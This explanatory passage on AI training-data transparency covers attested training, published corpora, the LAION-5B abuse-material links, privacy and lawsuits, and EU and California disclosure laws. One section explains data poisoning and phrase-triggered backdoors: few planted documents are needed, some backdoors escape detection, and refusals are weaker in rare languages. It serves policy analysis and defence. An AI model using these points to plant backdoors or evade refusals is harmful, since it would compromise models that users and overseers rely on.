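Attested training relies on hardware instead. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the computer's owner can't tamper with. The chip signs a record of the program it ran, and the program adds fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it produced. A user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the sealed area instead of the developer.

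Zingg and colleagues say this has worked only for small models and for further training of existing ones, but the hardware is improving quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that secure modes on graphics chips didn't yet support work split across several chips, which ruled out the largest training runs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between chips. A leading company trains on thousands of chips, though, and nobody seems to have attested a run of that size. For older hardware, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise: ordinary graphics chips do the heavy arithmetic, and a secure processor recalculates random samples of it.

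Attestation may not require publication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that a developer could use attestation to prove to a regulator that a forbidden dataset was not used in training, without revealing the data. But members of the public who want to check everything themselves still need the corpus to compare with the fingerprints.

### What outsiders can learn from the text

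Without such proof, people who study a published corpus have to trust that the developer trained the model on it. They can still learn a lot, because honest developers make plenty of mistakes. The makers of Soofi S didn't realise they had trained on benchmark questions until outsiders looked through the data.

Studying memorisation also depends heavily on access to the corpus. If a model writes a striking paragraph, a researcher with the corpus can search it for the same words. Without the corpus, the researcher can search the web, but finding nothing there proves little because the original page may have disappeared. Much of what people know about whose writing gets filtered out comes from published corpora, especially C4.

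Publishing the corpus also helps with accountability. When a dataset is found to be faulty, investigators can trace who supplied it and which other models used it. A regulator can check whether a developer took reasonable care to remove dangerous material. Zingg and colleagues point out that a closed developer could instead give a regulator private access, and even allow unannounced inspections. That might satisfy the law, but far fewer people would examine the data, and they would mostly check what the law requires them to check.

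Some defenders of openness add that even a small risk of exposure keeps developers honest. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this risk influences developers much if detection is very unlikely, and they worry that openness gives people a false sense of security.

When a corpus includes text written by other models, a developer can publish every word of it and still not know what a model will learn from it. Experiments have found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up the other model's traits through signals that readers wouldn't notice. Nvidia, for example, used a lot of model-written text in Nemotron's post-training.

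### LAION-5B

The best-known discovery in a published dataset was made in LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. It contained more than five billion captions, each with a link to an image on the web, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on part of it.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. He identified more than 3,000 suspected entries, largely by comparing the images' fingerprints with those of known illegal images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations.

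Thiel could investigate because LAION had published the links. A company that had collected images from the same web pages could have trained on the same material without anyone outside it knowing. Zingg and colleagues cite both Thiel's report and LAION's repair as research that can improve filtering.

But publication had also spread the links for well over a year. Although the images were already online, LAION had gathered their addresses into a dataset that people downloaded to fetch the pictures. Some of those people will have stored illegal images without knowing it, and LAION had no way to recall their copies.

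The case supports openness less than it appears to, because LAION could have asked child protection organisations to check the links before release. Fingerprints only match images that somebody has already identified, so such a check can't find everything, and later scrutiny would still have been useful. But for material this harmful, it makes sense for a few qualified organisations to search the data before it is published.

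### Does publication help people who plant text?

LAION had included those links by accident, but in data poisoning somebody plants text on purpose to change how a model behaves. An outsider may post the text where crawlers will find it, or an employee may add it to the training data. The aim is often a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a particular phrase appears in a prompt.

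Recent research suggests that the number of planted documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow, which makes them very hard to find by reading. If an attacker needed 300, fewer than one in a million of the 332 million documents in OPEN-1B's corpus would be poisoned, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. They might not recognise it either, because planted text can look harmless. Theorists have also proved that some backdoors would escape detection even by someone with full access to the model.

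An investigator who found poisoned text would struggle to establish who was responsible, because a dishonest developer could say that it came from the web.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing the data and weights doesn't meaningfully help detect poisoned models. It probably doesn't help outside attackers much either, since they already know that developers train on Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Publishing the corpus is useful after an attack, though, because once people know which phrase triggers the bad behaviour, they can search the corpus for it.

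Publishing the pipeline helps both attackers and reviewers more than publishing the corpus does. An attacker who knows exactly how a filter works can write text that passes it. But reviewers can read the code that selects and orders the documents, where someone could also interfere. If the developer publishes the corpus as a list of links, as with LAION-5B, the content behind them can change after reviewers have checked it.

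For other kinds of attack, the corpus may help the attacker more. It shows which languages are least common in the training data, and the model's refusals are often weakest in those languages.

One proposal would make it harder for a developer to poison its own model. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of a large pool of documents, then use a public source of random numbers to decide which of them to train on and in what order. Since the developer couldn't choose the sample, it would have to plant more poisoned documents in the pool, and reviewers would have more chances to notice them. However, confirming that the developer had trained on the sample would require something like Gensyn's replays or attested hardware.

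### Private text and lawsuits

Web crawls also collect personal information. Suppose someone posted their home address on a club's website and later had it removed. If a crawler saved the page first, the address may now be in thousands of copies of a published corpus, and the person probably doesn't know those copies exist.

Developers can run programs that delete names, phone numbers and similar details, but these programs sometimes remove harmless information and miss identifying information. They might delete the number of a public clinic, for example, and keep a sentence about "the only dentist on the island". Zingg and colleagues add that language models can infer private facts from text that most people would consider safe to publish.

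Keeping a corpus secret only partly protects the people in it, because researchers have extracted training text from closed models just by prompting them. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a passage. A stronger method, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the model, but it requires much more computation and makes the model's answers noticeably worse. Neither method protects people whose details appear in a published corpus, because anyone can read them there directly.

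Secrecy gives developers much better protection against lawsuits. An author who suspects that a closed model trained on a novel has to look for indirect evidence in the model's answers. If the developer has published the corpus, the author can search for the novel and give the result to a lawyer. Openness exposed the Pile's makers in this way over Books3. Baack and colleagues report that developers commonly cite the threat of such lawsuits as a reason for disclosing less.

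If two developers train on the same books, the one that says so takes the greater legal risk. Zingg and colleagues expect the risk to be greater still for a model that a government uses, because more people will examine it. Many developers therefore leave out contested text or publish only part of what they used. A law requiring all developers to disclose their training data would reduce this penalty for honesty, because a secretive company could no longer avoid the risk that an open one accepts.

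### The European Union's public summaries

The EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must list the web domains from which they took the most content, but not individual pages or works. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that companies can disclose less about licensed data. If a company adapts someone else's model, its summary covers only the data it added.

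The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. A company that fails to publish risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Revera's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*.

Most companies were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes an exhaustive search that found only five by 12 January 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reported that it had found 39 when enforcement began in August and thought 20 more models should have had one. The lab gave the summaries mostly a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and accused most companies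 of treating them as a formality.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* says that the lab has since found 80 summaries and that the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied. Enforcement seems to have produced more summaries, though not necessarily better ones. The template may limit their quality. Maynard calls it "deliberately modest" in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

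### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 kinds of information (Goodwin, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists them, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when developers collected it, and whether they used synthetic data. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

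The summaries companies have filed are mostly vague. OpenAI divides its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting around 2018. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. The statement acknowledges that Google may train on copyrighted works and consumers' information. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* reports that Anthropic says personal information enters its data as a by-product of collecting public web pages.

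*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* concludes that these filings are too vague to protect anyone's privacy or copyright, or to help people change how companies train their models. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was trained on a particular drawing. A summary might give the illustrator a lead by naming a source and the dates of collection, but the law doesn't clearly require a searchable list of works. Such a summary also wouldn't have revealed the benchmark questions in Soofi S or the illegal links in LAION-5B, both of which researchers found by examining individual entries.

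xAI has also filed a summary in broad terms, but it sued three days before the law took effect. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation. Its motion said that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the state, and a group of AI researchers filed another. The researchers argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and leaked test questions, as reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency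 Law* (2026).

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so companies must still file.

A rival could probably learn little from a summary with not much more detail than "public internet data". xAI has more reason to fear that California will later demand greater detail, because the statute is unclear about how much it requires. At the November hearing, one of the judges asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.
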